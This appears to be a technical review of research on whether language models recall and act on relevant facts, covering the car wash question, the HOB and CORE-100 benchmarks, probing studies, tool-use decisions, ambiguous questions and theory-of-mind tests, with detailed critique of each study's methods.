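Even strict deletion can't remove every clue. A list of the other nine kings rules out nine wrong answers, and facts that a model wrote while working towards an answer are likely to hint at it. A crossed design would help here too, by giving the model the facts it recalled for a different question with the same type of answer and measuring how much of the benefit remains.

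Replacing the reasoning with filler, "Let me think." repeated to the same length, still raised accuracy compared with having reasoning off, from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered. *Think Fast* found almost no benefit from filler, but it put the filler after the question rather than in place of the model's reasoning.

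On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as filler increased to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a larger reasoning budget will help a model recall more of what it has stored.

A recall rate is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the model could think first and how many attempts it had. GPT-5 recalled 62% of the Wikipedia facts with thinking off, and 84% if facts it recalled only with thinking also count. Calderon and colleagues use "availability" for getting at least one correct answer in several attempts, which is a more lenient measure than the rate of correct answers over all runs. In the larger Gemma 3 models, asking for step-by-step reasoning made at least one correct answer more likely but consistently correct answers less likely.

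The same applies to considerations that nobody asks about. If a model mentions the Louvre's closing day in 20% of runs, the evaluator should report whether reasoning was on, how long the reasoning could be, and that the 20% refers to single runs. With a different budget, the same model might mention it far more or less often.

### Why contribution is mostly untested

In these experiments, the fact is the answer, so removing "Bobby Paterson" from the reply to a question about the bassist leaves nothing to compare. An evaluator can measure a fact's contribution only when the fact affects some further output, as the closing day affects the plan for Paris.

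The facts that a model recalls along the way do bear on its answer. Gekhman and colleagues came close to testing contribution when they replaced these facts with filler and generated the answer again. But they replaced the whole list at once, so the comparison doesn't show what any one fact added. For the Nepal question, they could have removed one king at a time.

They also checked whether recalling wrong facts leads to wrong answers, using a model with web search to verify each fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the recalled facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

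Hard questions could produce both wrong facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Plotting each question's accuracy with wrong facts against its accuracy without them gave lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would suggest no difference. These slopes are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the rates rest on as few as ten runs and random error in the rates can itself pull a slope below 1. Runs with a wrong fact may also have gone wrong before the model wrote it. A direct test would correct the wrong fact and resample from there to see how many answers change.

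## The car wash question: a fact that models overlook

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four leading language models that they wanted to wash their car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The fact in the car wash question is separate from the answer, unlike the facts in the recall tests, so an evaluator can change it and see whether the model's choice changes too.

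In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company whose software gives customers access to many models. Each model had to pick "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 picked "walk". When he ran each model ten more times, only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% picked "drive".

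Some of the reasons don't fit the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but it picked "walk". Perplexity's Sonar correctly picked "drive" on the single run, but it didn't mention that the car had to be at the wash. It argued instead that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs it made the same argument and picked "walk".

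### Distance against purpose

*The Model Says Walk* examines the question in much more detail. Its researchers have substantially revised the paper and now treat some of their earlier evidence as unreliable.

They began with seven open models of 4 to 120 billion parameters. Instead of letting the models write a reply, they started it with "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

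s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means the model favours walking. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, the score should start positive and turn negative as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance. The paper calls an unstated requirement, such as the car having to be there, a *constraint*. The constraint would then act as a gate, meaning that distance wouldn't matter once it applied.

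None of the models behaved like this. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave walking about 4,400 times the probability of driving for the coffee shop, and about 130 times for the car wash. It first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. So the purpose of the trip affected the choice, but it only shifted the curve towards driving.

The researchers found the same pattern with a petrol station and a tyre shop. In all 21 combinations of model and scenario, the constraint moved the average score towards driving, by 0.2 to 11.2. The curves with and without the constraint had a correlation of at least 0.80. However, two curves can be highly correlated even if one is much steeper, so their shapes are the better evidence.

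GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right, favouring driving even at 10 metres. But its score still varied with distance much as it did for coffee, with a correlation of 0.92. Its success also depended on the test. When Wunderlich worded the question slightly differently and required a reason, the same model was right in one run of ten.

A large enough shift can produce the right answer. In another sweep, the researchers varied the price of a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service needed. Five of six models rejected that business at every price from $0 to $500, although their curves with and without the constraint were still correlated. All of these scores describe answers given without reasoning, so a model that reasons first might do better than its curve suggests.

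The earlier version of the paper claimed that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. That range matches the results from replacing each phrase with one that contradicted it. In that test, the distance became 100 kilometres, a far more extreme change than having the user buy a coffee instead of washing the car. When the researchers blanked out the phrases instead, the ratios ranged from 1.3 to 37, and when they used vaguer phrases, from 0.5 to 19. The researchers now use the ratios only as a rough ranking.

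### Five hundred prompts with too many differences

The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) tests whether models overlook other unstated requirements. Each scenario contains a tempting cue, such as a short distance, a low price or a fast method, and a constraint that makes the tempting option useless. For example, nobody can carry a sofa home on foot, however close the shop is. The 500 prompts include 142 scenarios with an active constraint, 141 rewrites without it, and variants with a stronger cue or a more explicit constraint. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and Qwen3-32B marked the answers.

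The models did worst when an object had to be present, as in the car wash question. They answered 61.5% of those scenarios correctly, compared with 82 to 93% for the other four types of constraint. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

The earlier version of the paper drew two bolder conclusions from HOB. Accuracy was 15.3 points higher on prompts with a hint (74.5% versus 59.2%), which the researchers took as proof that the models had the knowledge but failed to activate it. They also found that 12 of the 14 models did worse on the rewrites without the constraint, which they took as a sign that many of the models' correct answers came from habitually picking the more cautious option.

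Neither comparison isolates the constraint, as one set of prompts in the current version shows. In the original, the user needs to get a car washed before a road trip. In the rewrite, the user is picking up a gift card from the car wash counter for a friend's birthday. The explicit version asks how to get the car to the car wash, which is a different question. Across 100 pairs, the rewrites differed from the originals in length by about 10 words on average, and any of the other changes could have affected the answer.

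The 15-point figure also may not compare the same scenarios with and without a hint. The 14 models' scores with a hint are all multiples of 1/37, so the hint group probably contained 37 prompts. The scores without a hint all fit a group of 348, but HOB has only 322 prompts that are neither hints nor rewrites. If these sizes are right, at least 26 of the 348 prompts were rewrites without the constraint, on which most of the models scored lower.

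The researchers now use HOB only to show how widespread the failures are. They built a smaller set to measure them.

### One scenario, four versions

That set, CORE-100, contains 100 scenarios, each in four versions. The Active version has an unstated constraint. The Removed version changes one fact so that the constraint no longer applies, and its length differs from the Active version's by at most two words. The Explicit version adds to the Active version a clause that states the constraint, and a control version has matched filler in place of that clause.

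Twenty people rated the scenarios, five for each version, and none of them saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five people who rated its Active version preferred the option that the constraint requires, and at least four of the five who rated its Removed version preferred the other option. Two more people then checked that only the intended fact had changed between versions.

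This excluded many scenarios. The researchers dropped one about a jeweller who supposedly couldn't replace a watch battery, because many jewellers can. Judging by its identifier, HOB's own car wash scenario was among 15 that failed the ratings even after a rewrite.

In July 2026, ten models each answered every version seven times by choosing between two options. A simple program read their choices, so these results don't depend on a judge.

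For each model, p<sub>A</sub> is how often it chose the constrained option (driving, in the car wash case) in the Active version, and p<sub>R</sub> is how often it chose the same option in the Removed version. The researchers define *selectivity* as the difference:

S = p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>

A model that always answers "drive" gets every Active question right, but its selectivity is 0 because the constraint doesn't change its answer. A model that always answers "walk" also scores 0, out of a maximum of 1.

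There are two ways to lose selectivity. *Omission* is ignoring a constraint that applies, and happens at a rate of 1 − p<sub>A</sub>. *Over-application* is acting on a constraint that doesn't apply, and happens at a rate of p<sub>R</sub>. A score that gives both versions equal weight is the average of the two accuracies:

B = ½[p<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p<sub>R</sub>)] = ½(1 + S)

Subtracting this from accuracy on the Active version gives the amount by which an Active-only test overstates performance:

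p<sub>A</sub> − B = ½[p<sub>R</sub> − (1 − p<sub>A</sub>)]

The overstatement is therefore half the difference between over-application and omission. If a model makes both errors equally often, the overstatement is zero, however many errors it makes.

| | p<sub>A</sub> | p<sub>R</sub> | S | Gain from stating the constraint, compared with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | +0.007 |
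| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | +0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | −0.010 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | +0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | +0.016 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | +0.107 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | +0.124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | +0.066 |
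| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | +0.161 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint in the Active version, so a test with only that version would give it a perfect score. But it also chose the constrained option in 18.4% of its answers to the Removed version, which lowers its average accuracy over the two versions to 0.908. Among the models, it ranks first on Active accuracy but fourth on selectivity.

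GPT-5.4 made both errors, omitting the constraint 8.4% of the time and over-applying it 30.6% of the time. Its Active accuracy of 0.916 exceeded its average accuracy of 0.805 by 0.111, which is half the difference between the two error rates. In 29 of the 100 scenarios, its most common answer was the constrained option in both versions, and in 8 it was the tempting option in both.

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they omitted them, so an Active-only test overstates every one, by about 0.04 to 0.11.

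Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, who scored 0.867. But the raters' score comes from the same ratings used to choose which scenarios to keep. At least four of five raters had to agree in each version, so their selectivity couldn't have been below 0.6. New raters would probably score somewhat lower.

The models rarely missed a constraint unless it required an object to be present. In the Active versions of scenarios, they chose the constrained option at least 92% of the time for every other type of constraint, but 73% of the time in the 16 scenarios that required an object. In those 16, GPT-5.4 chose it 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. The models over-applied all types of constraint at similar rates, from 19 to 28%.

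The Removed versions read slightly less naturally than the Active ones, with average ratings of 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 compared with about 4. Models may treat an odd question as a trick question, which could explain some of the over-application. The viral question may also have been in some models' training data and raised their Active scores.

### What the filler shows

Selectivity measures how much changing the fact changes the choice, so it is a form of counterfactual contribution by fact removal. It doesn't measure availability, because nobody counted how often the models mentioned the constraint. Comparing the Explicit version with the filler gives the corrected measure of ability.

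The filler had almost no effect, changing accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.1 points compared with the plain Active version. The gains from stating the constraint must therefore come from the content of the added clause. They were largest for the models that missed the most constraints. Llama 4 Scout gained the most, rising from 80.6% with filler to 96.7% with the constraint.

Claude Opus 4.6 gained nothing because it was already right 100% of the time with filler. A gain near zero can mean either that a model can't use a fact or that it already answers correctly without being given the fact. An evaluator should therefore report the accuracy in each condition as well as the difference.

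CORE-100 has no equivalent test for over-application. The researchers stated the constraint where it applied, but never stated that it didn't apply in the Removed version. If the user added that the car was already at the car wash, GPT-5.4 might stop recommending driving. That would suggest that it can set the constraint aside but doesn't do so unprompted. If it still recommended driving, the problem would be more serious.

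### Prompts that look like fixes

If models have the relevant knowledge but don't retrieve it, asking them to list what a goal requires should help. The researchers tested three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions for the goal, and break the goal into steps or resources. They had registered all 12 tests in advance.

Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, the only result that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. Some modest gains remain possible, since the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with the list of conditions was +0.027, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.10. Each instruction was tested in only one wording.

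For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions raised Active accuracy by 0.4 points and over-application by 4.9 points. A test with only Active scenarios would not have shown the increase in over-application.

A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was unavailable. The researchers left it out of the 12 tests because it nearly reveals the comparison they were measuring. The instruction raised DeepSeek R1's over-application by 31 points and barely changed its Active accuracy, so the model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

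On HOB, the instruction to list conditions made Llama 4 Scout less reliable on the scenarios with a constraint, which it was meant to help with. The share of these prompts that the model got right in all ten attempts fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The instruction had looked like a success because the share across all prompts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but that increase came from the rewrites without a constraint, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

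The same instruction improved GPT-5.4's performance on both kinds of HOB prompt, so the HOB and CORE-100 results conflict on whether the instruction helps that model. The two sets differ in wording, answer format and scoring, and it is unclear which difference is responsible. CORE-100 is the better measure of selectivity because the two items in each pair differ in only one fact.

### The judge that knew too much

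Evaluators often give an AI judge a description of what each question tests. They can easily reuse the same description for both versions of a paired question, and the researchers tested the effect of doing so.

GPT-5.4 marked 480 CORE-100 answers twice. In one round, it saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and it agreed on all 480 answers with the program that read the choices. In the other round, it also saw the constraint from the Active version. It then agreed with the program on only 25 of the 120 answers to the Removed version, but still agreed on all 360 answers to the other three versions.

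Of those 120 answers, 96 were correct, but the judge marked 95 of those 96 wrong. Its grades would have given an accuracy of under 1% instead of 80%. The judge was given the correct answer and still applied a constraint that no longer held, so an evaluator who relied on it would have attributed the judge's mistake to the model.

HOB's judge also received a description of the constraint, but for the rewrites the description said the constraint had been removed. Two people checked its marks and agreed with 87% and 75% of them on the rewrites, compared with 89 to 97% on the other prompts. Marking errors may therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy that the earlier version attributed to cautious models. But CORE-100 finds over-application in all ten models without using a judge, so the effect is real.

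### Do models know the constraint but not use it?

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) look inside two open models for the source of the failure. All three also worked on *The Model Says Walk*. They argue that models represent the constraint internally but don't reliably use it when deciding, and they break this claim into four conditions.

*Knowledge* requires a probe to detect from a model's activations whether the constraint applies. *Symmetry* requires the probe to work about equally well on Active and Removed prompts. *Routing* requires the strength of the probe's signal to predict how strongly the model prefers the right answer. *Repair* requires activation patching from an Explicit prompt into an Active one to strengthen the preference for the right answer, while patching the same activation into a Removed prompt changes little.

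They define a model as having an activation bottleneck if it meets the conditions for knowledge, symmetry and repair but fails the one for routing. The table shows the results for both models. The last two rows are in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 2.7.

| Condition | Required | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: probe accuracy | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
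| Symmetry: gap in probe accuracy | At most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing: rank correlation | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair: effect on Active prompts | Above +1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair: effect on Removed prompts | Within 1 nat of zero | −0.84 | +0.03 |

Li and colleagues call GPT-OSS-20B the textbook case of a routing failure, but it fails the repair condition, so by their own definition it doesn't have the bottleneck. Its results fit their explanation that the later layers don't use the constraint. They would fit equally well if the probe had detected something other than knowledge of the constraint.

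The second explanation is plausible because the probe learned to separate Active prompts from Removed ones, which contain different words. Any language model will represent "get my car washed" differently from "pick up a gift card". The probe could succeed by detecting this kind of difference even if the model didn't represent the fact that the car must be at the car wash. Li and colleagues put all versions of a scenario in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed just by memorising scenarios. But it could still learn phrases that tend to appear in rewrites, such as "pick up".

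The results from the early layers also suggest that the probe relies partly on the wording of the prompts. Its accuracy was 82% at the third of GPT-OSS-20B's 25 layers and 80% at the fourth of Qwen3-14B's 41 layers. The models would have had little chance to compute what a trip requires by those layers. A classifier given only the words of the prompts would show how much of the 88.0% and 94.5% comes from wording alone.

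The routing test is also hard to interpret. The right answer is to drive in an Active prompt and to walk in a Removed one. A model that used the constraint perfectly would strongly prefer the right answer in both, whether the probe's signal was high or low. If the correlation pools both kinds of prompt, it would be close to zero for a perfect model too.

Qwen3-14B provides the best evidence. The patch multiplied the average odds in favour of the right answer by about 590 on Active prompts. On Removed prompts, where the right answer is the opposite one, it reduced those odds by a factor of about 2.3. If the patch had only carried over the answer from the Explicit prompt, it should have pushed the Removed prompts much more strongly towards the wrong answer.

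Even so, the average odds on Active prompts were already about four to one in favour of the right answer before the patch. The patch could have raised the average by making correct answers more certain, so we can't infer from the rise how many wrong answers it corrected. The patch also needs a matched control. Copying an activation from a prompt with a filler sentence would show how much of the effect comes from adding any sentence at all.

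### Two item sets with nearly the same name

The 100 scenarios that Li and colleagues call CORE100 are not the CORE-100 that the human raters validated. Li and colleagues drew theirs from HOB and collected answers in May 2026, but *The Model Says Walk* didn't register the design of the validated set until July. They also describe their set as covering all 20 combinations of cue and constraint, although HOB contains only 15. The scores show which set it resembles. Each cell gives accuracy on Active and then on Removed prompts, in percent.

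| Model | HOB | CORE100, used by Li and colleagues | Validated CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 / 63.0 | 88.6 / 60.4 | 100.0 / 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.0 / 78.2 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 91.6 / 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.6 / 87.2 | 68.6 / 87.2 | 87.4 / 76.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.8 / 51.9 | 79.2 / 50.5 | 80.4 / 60.6 |

GPT-OSS-120B seems to omit constraints more often than it over-applies them on the HOB scenarios, and Li and colleagues classify it that way, but over-application is the more common error on the validated scenarios. They classify GPT-5.4 as balanced, though it over-applies constraints more than three times as often as it omits them on the validated scenarios. Their division of models into types therefore depends on scenarios that their co-authors no longer trust for this purpose.

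The filler also behaved differently in the set from HOB, where it lowered accuracy in every model, by 10 points in GPT-5.4. Subtracting the filler score therefore overstates how much the constraint helped. With the explicit constraint, GPT-5.4 scored 21.5 points higher than with filler, but only 11.6 points higher than with the plain Active prompt. A filler that lowers accuracy is a poor baseline, so an evaluator should always report the plain condition alongside it.

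The two sets of results differ even more on the effects of the prompting fixes. Li and colleagues report that asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions lowered its accuracy on Removed prompts by 45 points. On the validated scenarios, the same instruction raised over-application by 5 points. Thinking step by step made GPT-5.4 47 points worse in their tests and less than 1 point worse on the validated scenarios.

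One of their results suggests that the scoring is at fault. DeepSeek R1 answered 76.4% of Removed prompts correctly in their main test, but only 17 to 20% in a test of how the amount of reasoning affects the answer. R1 always reasons before it answers and has no setting for how much, so the requested amount had no effect on it. Since both tests used the same 100 scenarios, something other than the model's reasoning must have changed. The results table for the reasoning test also contains an impossible accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6.

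Qwen3-32B judged all 208,000 answers, using a prompt taken from the earlier version of *The Model Says Walk*. If the judge knew the Active constraint and enforced it on Removed prompts, that would produce this kind of collapse. It is uncertain whether the judge caused the collapse, but using a program to extract only the choice from each stored answer would settle it.

Li and colleagues also counted how often a model mentioned the constraint, which is the closest either paper comes to measuring availability. The rate was 30 to 50% without special instructions and 84 to 96% with them. However, a response counted as mentioning the constraint if it shared two meaningful words with a statement of it, so a reply to the car wash question could pass merely by repeating "car" and "wash". The researchers also treat a mention as the cause of any correct answer that contains it. But if 90% of all responses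 contain a mention, most correct answers will too, even if the mention has no effect.

The patching result for Qwen3-14B is the most worth repeating. The validated pairs differ in only a few words, so a probe would have far fewer wording differences to rely on. *The Model Says Walk* proposes probing and patching on such pairs as a next step. An evaluator could copy activations from both the Explicit version and the filler, then count how many wrong answers become right on Active prompts and how many right answers become wrong on Removed ones.

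## Needs a model recognises when asked but does not act on

Evaluators often test ability by asking about a consideration directly, for example whether a question is ambiguous or whether a task needs a calculator. A correct answer shows that the model can judge the consideration, but not that it can act on that judgement. Researchers call this difference a *knowing–doing gap*, a term that *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) traces to work by Pfeffer and Sutton in 2000.

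### When does a model need a calculator?

A weak model needs a calculator to multiply two large numbers that a strong model can multiply unaided. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines need by each model's own mistakes. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and was counted as needing a tool for a question unless all ten answers were right. The researchers then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model used it.

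The study tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA. A mismatch occurs when a model doesn't use a tool it needs or uses one it doesn't need. Mismatches occurred on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The table gives percentages for arithmetic, calculated from the published counts.

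| Model | Used calculator when needed | Used calculator when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never used one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 45 | 41.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 | 15 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 14 | 38.5 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | 31 | 54.0 | 52.1 |

Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often on problems it could reliably solve alone than on problems it couldn't. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, never using the tool would have produced fewer mismatches. The mismatch rate counts unneeded and missed calculator calls equally, although an unneeded call wastes a moment and a missed one can produce a wrong answer. Over 90% of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches were unneeded calls.

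To find out where the failure arises, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model needed the tool. They treated the probe's prediction just before the reply began as the model's recognition of the need. In the two models they traced this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the most common error by far was a correct prediction followed by the wrong action. This happened even when the probe was confident.

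The probe carries useful information. The researchers forced a tool call whenever it indicated a need and blocked the call otherwise, which cut Llama-3.1-8B's mismatches on new arithmetic problems from 37.8% to 14.8%. Qwen3-8B's fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, but taking away its calculator would have cut them to about 14%.

As in the car wash study, though, the probe may rely on surface features of the prompts. Long sums with large numbers cause more mistakes, so the probe could succeed just by detecting length. Its weaker results on TruthfulQA, where the wording is a poor guide to difficulty, fit this explanation.

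In a supplementary test, each model first said whether it needed a tool, yes or no, and then answered the question. On arithmetic, these judgements correlated with the actual need at only 0.07 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to every TruthfulQA question. Yet the models contradicted their own judgement on only 2 to 20% of the arithmetic problems. These results suggest that the models act fairly consistently on poor judgements, whereas the probe suggests that they recognise their needs but fail to act on them.

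Cheng and colleagues prefer the probe because users normally give a model a task without asking about its limits. This is a reasonable concern, since on 18 to 49% of questions, asking first changed whether the models used a tool. But to show that the probe had found something the model could act on, they would need to alter the activations along the direction that signals need and count the tool calls. They did this only with the direction from a second probe, which predicted the tool call itself, and it corrected 66 to 100% of the mismatched actions.

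*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also treats a probe's reading as knowledge. It reports a gap of 53 percentage points between a probe's score of 98.2% and the 45.1% of hazards that the model's answers caught in medical cases. However, the 98.2% is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, so the difference between the two figures is meaningless. A fair comparison would use the share of hazards that each detects at the same false alarm rate.

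### Tool use in newer models

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to name the tools that each of 1,076 tasks required and, in separate runs, to carry out the tasks. A fixed set of rules determined which tools were needed, and the need was usually obvious, as with live data that no model could have memorised.

When a task depended entirely on tools, every model scored at least 96% for naming the right ones, but scores for using them ranged from 56 to 97%. The gap was small for GPT-5.5 (98% for naming and 94% for using) and almost zero for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The version of Qwen3-235B that doesn't reason first scored 99% for naming and 57% for using, while the version that does scored 98% and 97%.

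Reasoning seems to have closed Qwen's gap, but some of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to use tools whether or not the task needs them. On tasks that needed no tools, the version without reasoning correctly used none in 45% of cases, compared with 19% for the version with reasoning. Some car wash prompts similarly made models apply a constraint everywhere.

GPT-5 answered that no tool was needed in 94% of the tasks that needed none, but it completed only 59% of them without using one. Seven of the 18 models used no tool more often than they answered that none was needed. GPT-4o, for example, answered that no tool was needed in 24% of these tasks and used none in 46%. Asking a model to name the necessary tools may suggest that some are necessary, in which case its answers would understate how often it recognises that none are.

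### Ambiguous questions

The question "Who played Annie?" has several right answers because there are several film versions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models notice such ambiguity and ask which version the user means. They took 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Its annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, answered the questions and, in separate runs, judged whether each was ambiguous. Another model checked the answers for clarifying questions.

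The table shows percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
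| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

No model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it.

The models clearly fail to ask, but the evidence that they recognise ambiguity is weaker than the first column suggests. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones, a difference of only 18 points. The largest difference among the ten models was 24 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Qwen2.5-14B showed almost none. Some of the false alarms may be real ambiguities that the annotators missed, but GPT-4o also flagged 65% of the questions that the annotators had rewritten to remove the ambiguity.

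Supplying Wikipedia passages with the questions made models ask for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages mainly as a sign that the question is answerable, which would explain why several models also judged fewer questions to be ambiguous. In their figures, however, nine of the ten models became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's difference rose from 24 to 34 points. The passages therefore improved recognition but reduced asking, which is better evidence of a gap between the two than the low rate of asking alone.

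A model can also handle ambiguity without asking a question. A reply that named the actress in each version of *Annie* would help the user, but the marking scheme counts it as a plain answer.

### What Mary knows

Suppose a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Does she know about the mould? Will she pay for the can or report the mould? If she pays, is that reasonable? She doesn't know about the mould, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable.

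Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote these three questions for each of the 1,147 short stories in *SimpleToM*, named after *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. A story's three questions all depend on the same fact about what the character knows, and each has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers also reminded some models of their earlier reasoning by adding the first question and the model's own answer to the prompt before asking one of the other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with results after a reminder in brackets.

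| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 (82.8) | 15.3 (42.2) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 (89.5) | 10.0 (25.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 (96.9) | 24.9 (84.1) |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The first three models did far worse than chance on the last question, so they weren't guessing. They seem to have judged Mary by what the story reveals about the crisps rather than by what she could know. Rewording the question didn't bring any of them above 30%.

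The reminder recovered most of the lost accuracy in predicting behaviour, so the models could use the fact there but usually didn't without being reminded, much like a child with a production deficiency. When judging the behaviour, GPT-4o and Llama still did worse than chance even when given the answer, which at first seems to be a different problem.

However, both scores rose sharply with another prompt, which told the models to think step by step and to consider what each person was or wasn't aware of. GPT-4o then judged 86.7% of the behaviours correctly and Llama 79.9%, although neither received its earlier answer. When the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning, they reached just 39.2% and 35.2%. Both models could therefore apply the fact when judging behaviour, and an evaluator who had tried only the reminder would have underestimated them.

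The reminder both supplies the answer and signals that awareness matters. Repeating the question without the answer would separate these effects, and a comparable reminder about an irrelevant detail would control for the added text.

A more serious weakness is that the character is unaware in every story, so any hint that draws attention to ignorance pushes the model towards the right answers. A car wash test with only Active scenarios would have the same problem. Gu and colleagues chose unaware characters because a model could correctly predict what a fully informed character would do from the facts alone. But they could have included some informed characters as controls. If the crisps were in a clear jar with the mould in plain view, a model that still called Mary's purchase reasonable would be over-applying the idea that people don't know things.

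The problem persists in models newer than those of 2024: GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in these results, and its score drops 58 points from the first question to the last. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Setting OpenAI's o1 to high effort raised its scores on the second and third questions by about one point each. On theory-of-mind tasks more generally, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that reasoning models mostly do no better than comparable models that don't reason, and that more effort can make them worse. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning.

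### Other explanations for the gap

The question "Does Mary know about the mould?" points the model to the consideration, as the direct questions in the recall tests do. Su and Cardie's prompt went further by defining ambiguity and asking for a list of possible interpretations. Asking a model whether it is being tested likewise points it to the possibility of a test. In all these cases, a correct judgement followed by a poor action may only mean that the consideration had low availability.

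To check this, an evaluator can put the direct question before the task, without an answer, and compare the result with what happens after an irrelevant question of the same length. If the model acts better after the direct question, it probably failed before because nothing directed it to the need. The evaluator can also use an open question, such as "What would you want to know before answering?", which invites the model to mention ambiguity without naming it.

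Acting on a need may also be harder than recognising it. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), four models managed a simulated inventory and detected 84 to 88% of the hidden disruptions. During long disruptions, they still ran out of stock in 34 to 43% of the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Some of these shortages may have been unavoidable rather than failures to act. Every model ran out more often in the weeks it diagnosed correctly than in those it didn't, and severe disruptions are probably easier to notice and harder to manage.

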